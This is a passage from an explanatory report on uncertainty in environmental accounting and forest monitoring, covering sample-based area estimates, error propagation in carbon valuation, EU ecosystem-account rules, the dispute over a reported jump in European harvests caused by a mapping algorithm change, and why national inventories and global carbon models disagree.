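Pixel counts add up, as accounts require. Apart from rounding, the map's changes for the two short periods sum to its change for the long one, and the closing area of one period is the opening area of the next. The sample estimates are not consistent in this way. They put bare and built-up land in 2018 at 8,259 hectares as the closing area of the first period but 7,895 hectares as the opening area of the second. The gap of 364 hectares is well within the margins of error, but it is larger than the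 234 hectares of change in the first period. Venter and Barton regard this inconsistency as perhaps the most important problem still to solve.

### The proposed uncertainty audit

SEEA Ecosystem Accounting gives compilers no guidance on measuring or disclosing uncertainty, so Venter and colleagues propose a standard for an "uncertainty audit". Venter and Barton liken it to an information systems audit, in which auditors examine the systems that produce a company's accounts. Compilers would estimate areas from a probability sample and publish the uncertainty intervals. An office that could not afford a sample could still calculate areas by counting pixels, but it would have to disclose this and warn that the areas may be biased.

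The audit is also easier with fewer classes. Oslo's accounts used four. The global typology that SEEA recommends had 108 types at the level used for reporting, which gives 11,664 possible combinations of opening and closing type, too many for any realistic sample to cover.

Tregubova, Smets and colleagues (2026) make similar demands in a checklist for mapmakers in *Ecosystem extent mapping in a global monitoring context*. They also raise a difficulty that the Oslo study mostly avoided by using broad classes. A satellite records the surface, but an ecosystem is a community of living things and its environment. Land cover maps often label savanna as degraded forest, for example. Field experts also disagree, with inconsistencies of up to 51% between their ecosystem maps, so better images alone will not settle which class is right.

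According to *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products*, makers of class maps have good methods for estimating the uncertainty of a total area but weak ones for single pixels. Tregubova, Clappe and colleagues (2026) address the pixel problem with conformal prediction in *Spatially-explicit uncertainty assessment of ecosystem extent mapping*, and test the method on a 2024 map of the Oslo region. Suppose a model gave the true class a probability of at least 0.2 at 900 of 1,000 reference points. For every other pixel, analysts list all the classes with a probability of at least 0.2. One pixel might get "forest" and another "grassland or heath". If the reference points represent the region, about nine lists in ten will contain the true class. The lists show users where the classification is uncertain.

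A third proposal concerns the accounts as a whole. Czúcz, Venter and Barton warn in a 2026 *Nature* comment, reported in AlphaGalileo's *Nature is not a balance sheet* (2026), that uncertainties build up from one account to the next and can produce artefacts. They suggest Bayesian methods, already used in carbon and material flow accounting, as part of the solution. These methods could help with the Oslo gap by treating both 2018 figures as uncertain estimates of the same area. If the two estimates were independent, weighting each by its precision would give about 8,040 hectares, and compilers could then adjust the changes to match.

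### How the errors multiply

In the carbon example, suppose that the errors in the four factors are independent. The relative error of the product is then approximately

√(0.15² + 0.20² + 0.30² + 0.40²) = √0.3125 = 0.56, or 56%.

The value is therefore $660 million with a standard error of about $370 million. The formula is an approximation for small errors, and the exact relative standard error for independent factors is 59%. If each factor is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given ratio, the 95% range runs from about $230 million to $1.9 billion.

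The largest errors account for most of the total error. A perfect map of forest area would reduce the total only from 56% to 54%, whereas a perfect price would reduce it to 39%. So an uncertainty audit of the extent account would do little to make this monetary figure more precise. The audit would matter much more for trends, because errors in the price and the yearly charge cancel out of year-to-year percentage changes if compilers hold both constant.

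Errors in area can also matter more when a map has many classes with very different values per hectare, since a few hectares wrongly assigned to a valuable class add a lot to the estimated value. Venter and Barton cite a 2015 study by Foody in which correcting the errors in a six-class land cover map of the United States cut the estimated value of ecosystem services from $1,118 billion to $600 billion a year.

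The errors are often not independent. If a model mistakes open woodland for dense forest, it may overstate both the forest area and the carbon per hectare. Two errors that always move together add directly, so 15% and 20% make 35% instead of 25%, and the total error rises from 56% to 61%. If all four errors moved together, the total would be 105%.

Errors shared across regions matter more when compilers add up many regions. Suppose a country has 100 regions of equal value. If the errors in area and carbon are independent between regions, their combined error shrinks from 25% to 2.5% in the national total. But every region uses the same price and yearly charge, so the combined 50% error from those two factors does not shrink, and the national total has an error of about 50% however many regions it includes.

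### Why a field sample cannot check a price

Analysts can correct the first two factors because crews can measure the forest, but for most ecosystem services there is no sale to observe. SEEA uses exchange values, the prices at which services are or could be exchanged, so the compiler has to estimate that price for any service that is not sold.

The CSO, Ireland's statistics office, reviewed 20 official publications covering 18 countries and regions. It found 125 valuations, which used 15 methods. Sixteen were of global climate regulation, the service that includes carbon storage. Eight of these used directly observed prices, mainly from national carbon prices or trading schemes. Five used the social cost of carbon, two used prices from similar markets, and one used the cost of replacing the service.

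These methods measure different things. The price in a trading scheme depends partly on how many permits the government issues. The social cost of carbon estimates the future damage from one more tonne of emissions, and it depends on assumptions about growth, climate and the weight given to future generations. SEEA gives priority to observed prices, and the CSO's summary lists the social cost of carbon among methods that may not be consistent with exchange values. Using the preferred method does not make a price accurate in the way a biomass estimate can be, because even a permit price known to the cent may be the wrong price for carbon that nobody sells.

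The 40% in the example is therefore a judgement about how far reasonable prices differ, and more data from the forest would not reduce it. A more informative account would give the tonnes with a confidence interval, then show the monetary value at several stated prices.

### Should offices publish the values?

The main argument for publishing monetary values is that services without a price are easy to ignore in budgets. The ONS says that tangible valuations help society consider how scarce nature is and whether its use is sustainable. Money also provides a common unit. Randen and colleagues point out that extent, condition and services are measured in different units, which makes it hard to tell whether a gain in one service came at the expense of another. Uncertainty alone is a weak objection, because national accounts contain estimates too. Venter and Barton note past revisions to gross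 domestic product of 60% in Ghana, 15% in China and 7% in the Netherlands.

The UK accounts also show how a monetary total can mislead. They put the annual value of ecosystem services at £41 billion in 2023 and the asset value at £1.6 trillion. The British definition of services includes oil and gas, and the value of non-living services fell from £32 billion in 2022 to £7 billion in 2023, largely because energy prices had been high in 2022. Cooling by parks and lakes is valued more highly where economic output is higher, so the same drop in temperature is worth more in Westminster than in a poorer district. The health benefits of visits to nature account for £508 billion, almost a third of the asset value.

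Missing services also distort the total. The national accounts leave out flood protection, which the ONS estimates only in separate accounts for particular habitats, so a floodplain that protects a town adds nothing to the national total for that protection. The ONS calls its valuation partial or a minimum and advises readers not to compare it with earlier editions, because methods change. Readers who see only the £1.6 trillion figure may miss these cautions.

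The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, takes a middle position, arguing that governments can use natural capital in project appraisal and risk analysis without putting uncertain, early-stage valuations on their balance sheets. This fits the error calculation. An appraisal of two road routes uses the same carbon price for both, so an error in the price may not change which route ranks higher, though it can if the routes also differ in other costs. A balance sheet total includes the whole error in the price.

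### What the rules require

European Union law so far requires only physical ecosystem accounts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 691/2011*, adopted in November 2024, added ecosystem accounts to the environmental accounts that member states must compile.

| Account | First reference year | First data due | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent and condition | 2024 | End of 2026 | Every three years |
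| Services, in physical units | 2024 | End of 2026 | Yearly if the Commission supplies modelling tools, otherwise every three years |
| Conversions between ecosystem types | 2027, covering change since 2024 | End of 2029 | Every three years |
| Monetary values | None | None | None |

The regulation defines 12 ecosystem types, from settlements and cropland to marine ecosystems. It covers seven services: crop provision, pollination, wood provision, air filtration, global climate regulation, local climate regulation and nature-based tourism. It does not cover flood protection. Member states with no more than 0.3% of the Union's land area do not have to report. The regulation added three modules, on ecosystems, forests and environmental subsidies, and eight countries obtained one or two extra years for at least one of them.

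Countries may use satellite data if the resulting accounts are comparable and meet the quality requirements. They must file quality reports and give the Commission details of the quality of any new method. But the regulation does not require a probability sample, and its reporting tables have no column for confidence intervals. Countries report extent in thousands of hectares and conversions in single hectares, although the conversion figures are less certain. Twelve ecosystem types allow 132 kinds of conversion. Even 50 sample points for each would require 6,600 points, though some conversions rarely happen and would need none.

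Some physical figures also depend on assumptions. The regulation uses the size of the harvest to approximate the ecosystem's contribution to crops, but the harvest also depends on fertiliser, machinery and labour. The European Commission's *The implementation of Regulation (EU) No 691/2011 on European environmental economic accounts* (2025) reports that Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, gives countries a modelling tool and EU-wide data for ecosystem services generally, and that countries using them have little left to do. This makes the accounts easier to compare, but an error in the tool or data would affect every country that uses them. Randen and colleagues warn that generic data can misrepresent Nordic ecosystems, including Finland's peatlands and Norway's mountains.

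The regulation required the Commission to assess the feasibility of monetary values within 18 months of its entry into force, after which the Commission may propose a law on them. In December 2025 the Commission said it was not the right time to propose new modules unless policy demand for them increased. Work on a common method has continued. CEN-CENELEC's *Draft CWA for comment* (2026), from the European standards bodies, invited comments until 7 April 2026 on good practice for valuing ecosystem services in monetary and other terms.

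Tregubova and colleagues found no state outside the EU where ecosystem accounting is mandatory, though the EU regulation also applies to Norway and Iceland. The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, agreed in 2022, asks its signatories to report the extent of their natural ecosystems in a form that follows SEEA. Tregubova and colleagues note that policies generally expect mapmakers to document accuracy but set no numerical threshold for it.

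### China's gross ecosystem product

Gross ecosystem product is the total monetary value of the services that ecosystems in an area provide in a year. Chinese researchers and local governments have promoted it as a counterpart to gross domestic product. In the CSO's review, two Chinese provinces were among the places that valued the most services. Guangxi valued 14, more than any other country or region, and Guizhou valued 11.

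China's central government has encouraged using the figure to assess officials. In April 2021 guidance, the Communist Party and the State Council told provinces to explore including it in performance evaluations of local party committees and governments. The guidance also promoted using valuation results as a reference in the audits officials undergo when they leave a post. It did not make the figure a compulsory part of every official's score.

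If a province scored officials this way, its choice of prices would affect the result as much as the state of the forest. In the carbon example, a rise in the price from $50 to $60 a tonne would raise the value of the service by 20% even if the forest had not changed. Fixed prices would remove that effect, and the score would then depend on the area and carbon estimates.

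## Algorithm changes mistaken for changes in the forest

Officials' scores, emission trends and forest payments all depend on comparing one year's estimate with another's. The comparison can be wrong even when every new map is better than the last. A new satellite sensor records cleaner images, more images a year leave fewer clearings hidden by cloud, and a retrained model detects clearings that the old one missed. If analysts measure clearing by counting pixels, these improvements look like extra clearing.

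Suppose loggers cut exactly 100,000 hectares of a country's forest every year. For five years the mapping model detects 70% of the harvest, and then a new model detects 90%. Suppose also that neither model produces false positives.

| | True harvest before and after (ha per year) | Mapped harvest before and after (ha per year) | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant harvest | 100,000 and 100,000 | 70,000 and 90,000 | +29% |
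| Constant harvest, with some old harvest detected late | 100,000 and 100,000 | 70,000 and 100,000 | +43% |
| Harvest falls by a fifth | 100,000 and 80,000 | 70,000 and 72,000 | +3% |

Late detection makes the false rise larger. The old model missed 150,000 hectares of harvest over the five years. If the new model finds a fifth of that and assigns it to the first three years it covers, it adds 10,000 hectares to each of those years. The change of model can also hide a real fall in harvest, as in the last row.

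Dividing each mapped area by the detection rate for its own period removes the false trend, since 70,000 ÷ 0.70 and 90,000 ÷ 0.90 both give 100,000. This requires reference data from both periods, because an accuracy report on the newest map alone would show only that the newest map is good.

### The reported jump in European harvests

In July 2020, scientists at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, reported a sudden rise in logging across the EU. *Abrupt Increase in Forest Harvested Area over Europe After 2015*, published in *Nature* by Ceccherini, Duveiller and colleagues, used Global Forest Change, the University of Maryland's yearly world map of tree cover loss. A machine-learning algorithm makes this map from Landsat satellite images. The JRC team counted the loss pixels in 26 countries, removed fires and major windstorms with a statistical rule,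 and treated the rest as harvest. To estimate biomass, they combined the result with a satellite-based biomass map for 2010 and national growth rates.

They reported that the area harvested each year was 49% larger in 2016–2018 than in 2011–2015, and that the biomass harvested each year was 69% larger. The press quoted the biomass figure. A news report, *Forest harvesting in Europe threatens climate goals* (2020), turned it into a 70% reduction in biomass, which would mean that most of Europe's forest had gone. The 69% is a rise in the yearly rate of removal, and for decades Europe's forests had been growing faster than people cut them. They also reported a 43% rise in harvested area, but that compares 2016–2018 with 2004–2015.

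The biomass figure requires more assumptions than the area figure. It depends on the biomass map and assumes that every tree in a detected pixel was removed. If the newer algorithm detected more thinning, in which foresters remove some trees so that the others can grow, the calculation would treat each thinned pixel as if it had lost all its trees.

The team acknowledged possible bias in the map, especially around 2011, but judged the findings reliable. They had found that more than 82% of the losses the map detected in patches larger than 4.5 hectares were real. They had not checked how much loss the map missed, so they could not tell whether the share it detected had changed.

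### The objections and the revised figure

*Nature* published two critical comments in April 2021. In *Concerns about reported harvests in European forests*, Palahí, Valbuena and colleagues (2021) argued that most of the jump was an artefact. The co-authors, who included Peter Potapov, one of the map's makers, disclosed that its algorithm had undergone a major improvement in 2015. Similar jumps appeared at the same time in the map's data for temperate forests in Asia and North America. They also objected to the pixel counting and showed that some of the "harvest" was in places where insects or storms had killed the trees, such as the bark beetle areas of the Czech Republic. Europe's timber harvest rose by about 6% in official statistics, which Palahí and colleagues attributed mostly to recovery from the 2008–2012 recession.

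More than half of the reported increase came from Sweden and Finland. According to Wernick, Ciais and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying forest change in the European Union*, national data from the two countries showed a rise of only 10–11%. They also objected that the recent period was an economic boom and that the baseline covered only a fraction of a forest's decades-long management cycle. For France, Picard, Leban and Guehl (2021), in *Recent increase in European forest harvests as based on area estimates*, found that data on harvested volume from different sources disagreed and did not support the conclusion that the harvest had risen.

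Ceccherini and colleagues, in *Reply to Wernick, I. K. et al.; Palahí, M. et al* (2021), accepted that they should have used a sample, and drew one for Sweden and Finland. They took 1,846 random points from mapped loss and 3,491 from mapped stable forest. People then examined aerial photographs of each point and counted it as harvest only if it had lost more than half of its tree cover. The team used the stratified estimator and obtained these results:

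| Sweden and Finland | 2011–2015 | 2016–2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel count (ha per year) | 381,000 | 587,000 | +54% |
| Sample estimate (ha per year) | 387,000 ± 27,000 | 523,000 ± 51,000 | +35% ± 16 points |
| User's accuracy for loss | 84% | 75% | −9 points |
| Producer's accuracy for loss | 83% | 84% | +1 point |

In 2011–2015 the two accuracies were almost equal, so the pixel count was nearly right. In 2016–2018 there were more false positives, and the count was 12% too high. Among the sampled points mapped as loss, the share that had lost less than half of their tree cover rose from 16% to 25%, which is consistent with the map having started to detect thinning. The JRC team concluded that the algorithm change explained about a third of the increase they had reported for the two countries.

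They gave several reasons to think that the algorithm change could not explain the rest of the increase. They would expect a more sensitive algorithm to raise losses everywhere, but only 10 of the 26 countries had a statistically significant increase. Mapped loss from forestry rose by an average of 15% in Canada, China, Russia and the United States, compared with 59% in the EU before further natural disturbances were removed. The rise was also slightly larger in patches above two hectares than in smaller ones, where extra sensitivity should matter most.

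These arguments are weaker than the sample. On the day the exchange appeared, Weisse and Potapov (2021), in *Assessing Trends in Tree Cover Loss Over 20 Years of Data*, explained that the improvements had affected some regions more than others, and that after 2015 the map was more sensitive to selective logging in the temperate forests of Europe and North America. Thinned stands can cover many hectares, so a model that begins to detect thinning will add large patches as well as small ones.

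The two sides also disagreed about whether the JRC team should have known. Palahí and colleagues wrote that the Global Forest Watch website, which distributes the map, advised against using it for trends. The release notes at the time, in the University of Maryland's *Global Forest Change 2000–2019*, advised caution in combining data from before and after 2011. They also warned that Landsat 8, which supplied images from 2013, might have made the map more sensitive. They did not mention a change in 2015, but the Landsat 8 warning applied to the middle of the JRC team's baseline period. In a later *Note on the JRC Nature paper on harvest*, Grassi, Cescatti and Ceccherini listed four other papers that showed a jump in 2016 without discussing it as a possible inconsistency. The map's developers had co-written one of them.

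### The test against field plots

Meanwhile, a Nordic group including Breidenbach and Ellison had tested the map against more than 120,000 field observations from the Swedish and Finnish national forest inventories, whose crews revisit permanent plots every five years. The group submitted its results to *Nature* in January 2021, and released the data in March and a preprint in early April, before the JRC reply appeared. *Nature* declined the paper, and *Annals of Forest Science* published it in 2022. *Harvested forest area in Europe did not increase abruptly*, from NIBIO, the Norwegian bioeconomy institute where Breidenbach works, describes the test.

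The map detected about 60–70% of logging up to 2015 and a larger share afterwards, according to Science Norway's *Has there really been a recent increase in logging*. It also became better at detecting thinning. The researchers concluded that detection, not logging, had risen abruptly. Official statistics, which are based on timber deliveries, showed a moderate increase in logging in Finland and none in Sweden.

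Breidenbach told Science Norway that the figures mattered politically because a leaked draft of the EU's forest strategy considered banning clear-cutting, the normal harvesting method in the Nordic countries. The heads of the Swedish and Finnish inventories were among the co-authors, so both teams were defending data from their own institutions.

Ceccherini and colleagues at the JRC replied in *Potentials and limitations of NFIs and remote sensing* (2022). Harvest affects only 1–2% of forest a year, so few inventory plots record it, and the five-year inventory cycle leaves the year of harvest uncertain. The map and the inventory agreed on the year for only 35% of the Finnish plots and 20% of the Swedish ones. The Nordic researchers had used the map's year wherever the map showed a loss, which the JRC team called circular. A one-year error matters little within a period but a lot at the end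 of 2015, where the reported jump occurs. The team also pointed out that in the inventory data, final felling made up a much larger share of the managed area in Sweden in 2016–2018 than before.

In a final rejoinder, Breidenbach and colleagues said that adopting the map's year could only make the map look better. They argued that their sample was large enough without stratification and that they had measured false positives as well as missed harvests. They criticised the JRC sample because its interpreters had dated each harvest with mosaics of Landsat images, in which interpolation under cloud can shift the year. They also considered it bad practice to validate a Landsat product with Landsat data. The JRC team had already replied that interpreters used only aerial photographs to decide whether a harvest had happened. Breidenbach and colleagues limited the rejoinder to what they considered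 the main points and did not address the Swedish felling share.

### What the two sides conceded

Both sides agree that harvests rose to some extent, that the algorithm change inflated the reported rise, and that analysts should combine satellite maps with ground data. The JRC team accepted that important decisions should not depend on pixel counts, that the current map is unsuitable for measuring trends in area, and that thinned areas should count for only part of their biomass. Their crude method for removing storm and insect damage put salvaged timber at 6.3 million cubic metres a year in 2011–2015, whereas the 15 countries with statistics reported 41.7 million. But both sources show a rise of about 25 million by 2016–2018, so the error probably had little effect on the estimated absolute increase in harvest.

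The main disagreement is about how much harvest the map missed before 2016. The JRC sample gives a detection rate of 83%, and the field plots give 60–70%. By the JRC sample's estimate, the map correctly marked about 1.61 million hectares of clear-cuts in 2011–2015. If that was 83% of the total, the true area was 1.93 million hectares, and the annual area later rose by 35%. If it was 65%, the true area was 2.47 million hectares, or 495,000 a year, and the rise to 523,000 was about 6%. The field rate may cover more kinds of logging than clear-cuts, so this calculation shows only how sensitive the result is to the detection rate.

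The JRC sample provides limited evidence on this point. Its published error matrix implies that at most about 24 of the 3,491 points mapped as stable forest had a missed harvest in 2011–2015. The JRC team acknowledged that missed loss is difficult to estimate robustly when it affects so little land.

They also argued that critics had compared different things, because their method detects mainly clear-cuts while official statistics cover all harvests. Grassi and colleagues estimate that clear-cuts supply 45–50% of the EU's harvest, but this explains only part of the gap. If the 69% rise in biomass is reduced by a third, as the Nordic revision suggests, clear-cuts alone would have raised the total harvest by more than 20%, unless thinning fell. The official rise was about 6%. Official statistics undercount wood use, by up to 20% according to the JRC, but a steady undercount would not hide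 a trend. The evidence therefore favours a real increase in harvested area, well below the original estimate of 49%, though neither sample is enough to determine its size.

### Keeping a series comparable

The first safeguard is a record of every version, with the dates of changes to the model, training data, thresholds and input images. Global Forest Change now has a partial record. Global Forest Review's *Annual Tree Cover Loss Data Explained* lists five successive methods, for 2001–2012, 2013–2014, 2015–2017, 2018–2022 and 2023–2024. The 2015 change replaced a model that detected loss within four-year intervals with one that detects it year by year, using regional and local calibration. Users can also obtain old releases of the map to check what a past study used.

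Recording a change of method shows where the series breaks but does not repair it. The most complete fix is to run one model on all the images from every year. The University of Maryland planned such a "version 2.0" before the dispute, but Global Forest Watch's *Tree cover loss* (2021), a data page updated in April 2026, still warns that nobody has reprocessed the whole series. Global Forest Review's *Forest Loss* (2026) reports that annual loss rose 90%, from 13.4 million hectares in 2001 to 25.5 million in 2025, a period that spans all the changes of method. Annual loss may well have risen, but the maps alone cannot show by how much. Reprocessing also cannot add images that satellites never took, and Landsat collected fewer than 100,000 images worldwide in 2012, compared with more than 250,000 a year now.

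If reprocessing is impossible, analysts can run the old and new models on the same years. In the example at the start of this section, the new model finds 1.29 times as much harvest as the old one in an overlap year (90,000 ÷ 70,000). Multiplying the old series by 1.29 correctly makes the trend flat, but the level is still 10% too low because the new model also misses harvests.

The ratio between a new algorithm's estimates and the old one's can vary from year to year. Global Forest Watch's *A Fresh Look at Forests, 2011-2013* reports that the University of Maryland's updated algorithm found 6% more tree cover loss than the old version for 2011 and 22% more for 2012. An analyst adjusting the 2010 figure to match the new algorithm could justify adding anything from 6% to 22%, and a single year of overlap would have hidden that uncertainty.

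A fixed reference sample corrects both the trend and the level. Interpreters examine the same random locations for every year under the same rules, and analysts calculate each year's area from these readings. Weisse and Potapov recommend sampling as the most robust way to analyse trends, because changes in the map do not affect the estimates. But the interpreters' images also improve over time, so they may find more thinning in sharp recent photographs than in blurred old ones. An office can limit this bias by counting only changes that would be visible in the oldest images, such as clear-cuts.

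### The inventory rules

The greenhouse gas inventory rules treat a change of method as a possible source of bias. The IPCC's *Time Series Consistency* chapter tells compilers to use the same method and data sources in all years as far as possible. Otherwise the trend will reflect "the pattern of methodological refinements" as well as real changes in emissions. When compilers improve a method, they should therefore recalculate the estimates for earlier years too. A country that adopted a better forest map in 2016 but did not recalculate its 2011–2015 figures would breach this guidance, however accurate its new figures were.

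When a country lacks the data to recalculate fully, the IPCC allows "splicing", or joining two methods into one series. UN-REDD's *Time Series Consistency* (2021), a set of slides for countries that report forest emissions, lists four techniques. Overlap uses the ratio between the two methods, as above. The surrogate technique fills missing years using a related statistic, such as timber deliveries for harvests. Interpolation estimates values for years between two measurements, and extrapolation extends a series beyond the measured years. Both are risky for logging, because storms and timber prices can change the harvest sharply from year to year.

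### Silent updates to a commercial model

Global Forest Change is a public dataset with release notes, yet the effect of its 2015 change went undocumented for years. A commercial supplier could retrain its model or change its threshold between two annual deliveries without telling the statistical office. The office would not record the change or have any reason to recalculate, so it would unknowingly publish an inconsistent series. If the supplier had deleted the old model, nobody could use it to run an overlap year or reprocess the earlier figures.

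The same problem could affect an office that trains its own model on a supplier's embeddings. If the supplier regenerates the embeddings with a new foundation model, the office's results may change even though its own code has not.

A change in the model's detection rate could greatly alter a payment. In the earlier REDD+ example, the country earns $3.3 million for a true fall in clearing from 12,500 to 11,000 hectares. If the supplier's model detected 70% of clearing in the reference period and 90% in the reported year, the map would show a rise from 8,750 to 9,900 hectares, and the country would earn nothing. If detection fell from 90% to 70%, perhaps because the supplier had raised its threshold to reduce false positives, the map would show a fall from 11,250 to 7,700 hectares, and the country would earn $7.8 million.

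An office can detect many unannounced updates with little effort by submitting the same archived images each year and comparing the results pixel by pixel. If the supplier does not accept images, the office can ask it to map a past year again. A difference shows that something has changed, but not which version is more accurate.

To detect changes in the algorithm, the office needs its own reference sample, which works whatever the supplier does. With 100 known clearings in each period, a test at the 5% significance level would reveal a rise in the detection rate from 70% to 90% about 95% of the time. Revealing a rise from 83% to 88% as reliably would take about 1,300 clearings in each period. Because smaller changes can go unnoticed, the office also needs a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of every change, keep the old model available, and run both versions on at least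 two of the same years. Whether an office can get such terms depends partly on how much it relies on a single private supplier.

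## Estimates that disagree because definitions differ

Even if a mapping model never changed, people would still dispute forest figures, because two correct measurements can conflict if they count different things. Estimates of annual global forest loss range from about 4 million to 25.5 million hectares, and all of them may be right. The highest is Global Forest Change's figure for tree cover loss in 2025. *Monitoring forests from space* (2026), a blog post from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), puts deforestation at 10.9 million hectares a year and net forest loss at about 4 million. World Resources Institute's *Tropical Rainforest Loss Slowed in 2025, but Fire is a Growing Threat* reports that the tropics lost 4.3 million hectares of primary forest in 2025. This is close to FAO's net figure only by coincidence, because the institute's figure covers primary tropical forest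 and excludes regrowth, while FAO's covers all forest and subtracts new growth.

### One stand of trees under four definitions

The Global Forest Change maps define tree cover physically, as vegetation taller than five metres whose crowns cover more than a chosen share of the pixel, often 30%. FAO's definition of forest also depends on land use. It includes land of more than half a hectare with trees taller than five metres and crowns over more than 10% of the ground, or with young trees that will reach those thresholds, but excludes land used mainly for farming or building. An oil palm plantation therefore has tree cover but is not forest, while a clear-cut that a forester is about to replant still counts as forest even though it has no tree cover.

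Tree cover loss happens whenever trees disappear from a pixel, whether loggers, fire or a storm removed them, while deforestation requires the land to change to another use. The clear-cuts in the European harvest dispute were tree cover loss, but most of them were not deforestation, because the foresters expected the trees to grow back.

Suppose a farmer clears a five-hectare stand of old natural forest in 2018 and plants mango trees, whose crowns meet by 2026. The table applies four sets of rules to this land.

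| Rules | The clearing in 2018 | The land in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Forest Change | Tree cover loss | Tree cover |
| FAO | Deforestation | Farmland |
| India's forest survey | Loss of forest cover | Forest cover |
| Brazil's yearly Amazon count (2019 rules) | Nothing, because it ignores clearings under 6.25 hectares | Old forest |

If the farmer had sold the timber and let the forest grow back, the satellite map would still show a loss, but FAO would record no deforestation.

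FAO's figures for deforestation and net loss imply that the world gains about 7 million hectares of new forest a year. New forest takes time to absorb as much carbon as clearing released. If clearing a hectare releases 440 tonnes of CO₂ and a hectare of young trees absorbs 10 tonnes a year, the new hectare needs 44 years to absorb that much, although the net change in area is zero from the start.

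Rapid alerts, unlike annual totals, are meant to show rangers where to go, so speed matters more than completeness. *Forest Monitoring, Land Use & Deforestation Trends*, the home page of Global Nature Watch (called Global Forest Watch until 2026), offers weekly alerts of tree cover loss in the tropics. Each alert is dated to when the system detected the clearing, which may be months after the trees fell if cloud hid the ground. The sum of a year's alerts is therefore a poor estimate of that year's loss.

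### The gap between global models and national inventories

The largest disagreement of this kind is about whether the world's land use adds carbon dioxide to the air or removes it. *The LULUCF Data Hub* (Melo, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compares averages for 2001–2023. National inventories add up to a net removal of 3.4 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO₂ a year, while the Global Carbon Budget, a yearly assessment by carbon-cycle researchers, estimates a release of 4.7 Gt. The 8.1 Gt gap is about a fifth of the world's fossil fuel emissions. *Differences in anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions estimates explained* (Lamb, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at about 8.9 Gt for the ten years to 2023.

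The gap has widened partly because countries revised their inventories. For 2005–2015, the inventories available in 2018 added up to a net emission of 0.1 Gt a year, while the current ones add up to a net removal of 3.3 Gt a year. More developing countries now report, their reports are more complete, and Russia substantially raised its estimate of its forest sink after a new forest inventory.

Most of the gap comes from the managed-land rule. Under the IPCC's guidelines, a country reports all emissions and removals on the land it manages and none on the rest. Land counts as managed if people have intervened there for production, ecological or social purposes, which can include national parks and areas with fire protection. Each country decides which of its land counts as managed. That includes 99% of forest in the European Union, 97% in the United States, 82% in Russia, 62% in Canada and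 about half in Brazil.

The rule exists because a field crew that returns to a tree after five years can measure how much it has grown but not why. Trees grow faster when the air holds more CO₂, an effect called CO₂ fertilisation, and nitrogen pollution and longer growing seasons can add to the growth. Researchers call these indirect human effects, and most inventories include them wherever the forest is managed.

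The Global Carbon Budget takes its land-use figure from bookkeeping models, which use records of clearing, logging, replanting and other human activity on the land to calculate the carbon each action released or absorbed. These models leave out the indirect effects, which the budget assigns to the natural land sink and estimates with separate vegetation models. Satellite-based carbon maps have a third boundary, since they cover every forest regardless of who manages it or why it grows.

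The next table applies the three conventions to an invented country, in millions of tonnes of CO₂ a year.

| | Bookkeeping model | National inventory | Satellite carbon map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers clear 10,000 hectares | +4.4 | +4.4 | +4.4 |
| Forest returns on abandoned farmland | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Managed forest grows faster because of extra CO₂ | Not counted | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Unmanaged forest grows faster because of extra CO₂ | Not counted | Not counted | −2.0 |
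| Total | +3.4 | +0.4 | −1.6 |

Every cell is correct, but the country appears as a clear source of emissions, roughly neutral, or a sink depending on the column. The real global figures for forests fall in the same order. Melo and colleagues give +3.9 Gt for the bookkeeping models, −3.2 Gt for the inventories and −5.8 Gt for Global Forest Watch's carbon model.

Countries also apply the inventory rules differently. According to Lamb and colleagues, Australia and Canada use an option to exclude wildfires on managed land, and the regrowth that follows, from their national totals. Other countries have so far counted both.

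### Translating one estimate into the other

In July 2024 the IPCC brought together 111 modellers, satellite researchers and inventory compilers from 46 countries in Ispra, Italy. The meeting's report, IPCC (2024), treats neither the models nor the inventories as superior, but proposes translating the models' results into the inventories' terms. The reverse is impractical because compilers cannot split measured growth by cause and governments have already agreed to the inventory rules. The report also recommends that future assessments publish the original results beside the translated ones, and that countries publish maps of their managed land where they can.

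Melo and colleagues carry out the translation in two steps. They sort every estimate into the same classes, such as forest, deforestation and drained organic soils. Then they change the boundary. For the bookkeeping models, this means adding the part of the natural sink that lies in managed forest, which they take from 17 vegetation models and a map of managed forest:

translated flux = bookkeeping flux + natural sink in managed forest
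= 4.7 − 6.3 = −1.6 Gt of CO₂ a year.

The gap to the inventories' −3.4 Gt falls from 8.1 to 1.8 Gt, so the boundary accounts for nearly four fifths of the original gap. Dropping unmanaged forest from the satellite model moves its total from −5.8 to −3.5 Gt, close to the inventories' −3.2 Gt.

The remaining 1.8 Gt does not prove that either side is wrong. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) gives land-use emissions for 2025 an uncertainty of 0.7 Gt of carbon, or 2.6 Gt of CO₂, at one standard deviation. *Emerging climate impact on carbon sinks in a consolidated carbon budget* also revises the models' estimates of land-use emissions upwards and of the natural land sink downwards. Higher land-use emissions would widen the original gap, and a smaller natural sink would reduce how much of it the translation can close.

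The two estimates agree more closely worldwide than they do country by country. After translation, the bookkeeping estimate for forests is 0.7 Gt above the inventories worldwide, but it is lower in 74 countries, by 2.5 Gt in total, and higher in 111 countries, by 3.3 Gt. The absolute differences add up to 5.8 Gt, eight times the net figure. A referee raised this point in September 2026 comments on the journal's page for *The LULUCF Data Hub*, and added that inventories should not be treated as the true value. In eight countries the translation made at least one of the gaps larger.

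Some of these differences probably come from errors. Nigeria, Peru and Cameroon lack data on the carbon that their forests absorb, and Colombia and Ecuador assume that their primary forests absorb as much carbon as they release. The map of managed forest is also approximate, because for Russia and most developing countries the researchers had to treat large undisturbed forests as the unmanaged ones. The satellite model shows deforestation emissions rising, while the inventories show them stable or falling slightly. Melo and colleagues suggest that this may come from inconsistency over time in the model's underlying map, Global Forest Change.

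### Why the boundary matters for climate targets

Suppose a country emits 50 million tonnes of fossil CO₂ a year and its managed forests absorb 50 million, of which 40 million come from CO₂ fertilisation. Under the inventory rules it has reached net zero. But the models used to calculate the world's remaining carbon budget already include those 40 million tonnes of forest absorption. Subtracting them from the country's fossil emissions counts the same removal twice, and under the models' definition the country still has net emissions of 40 million tonnes.

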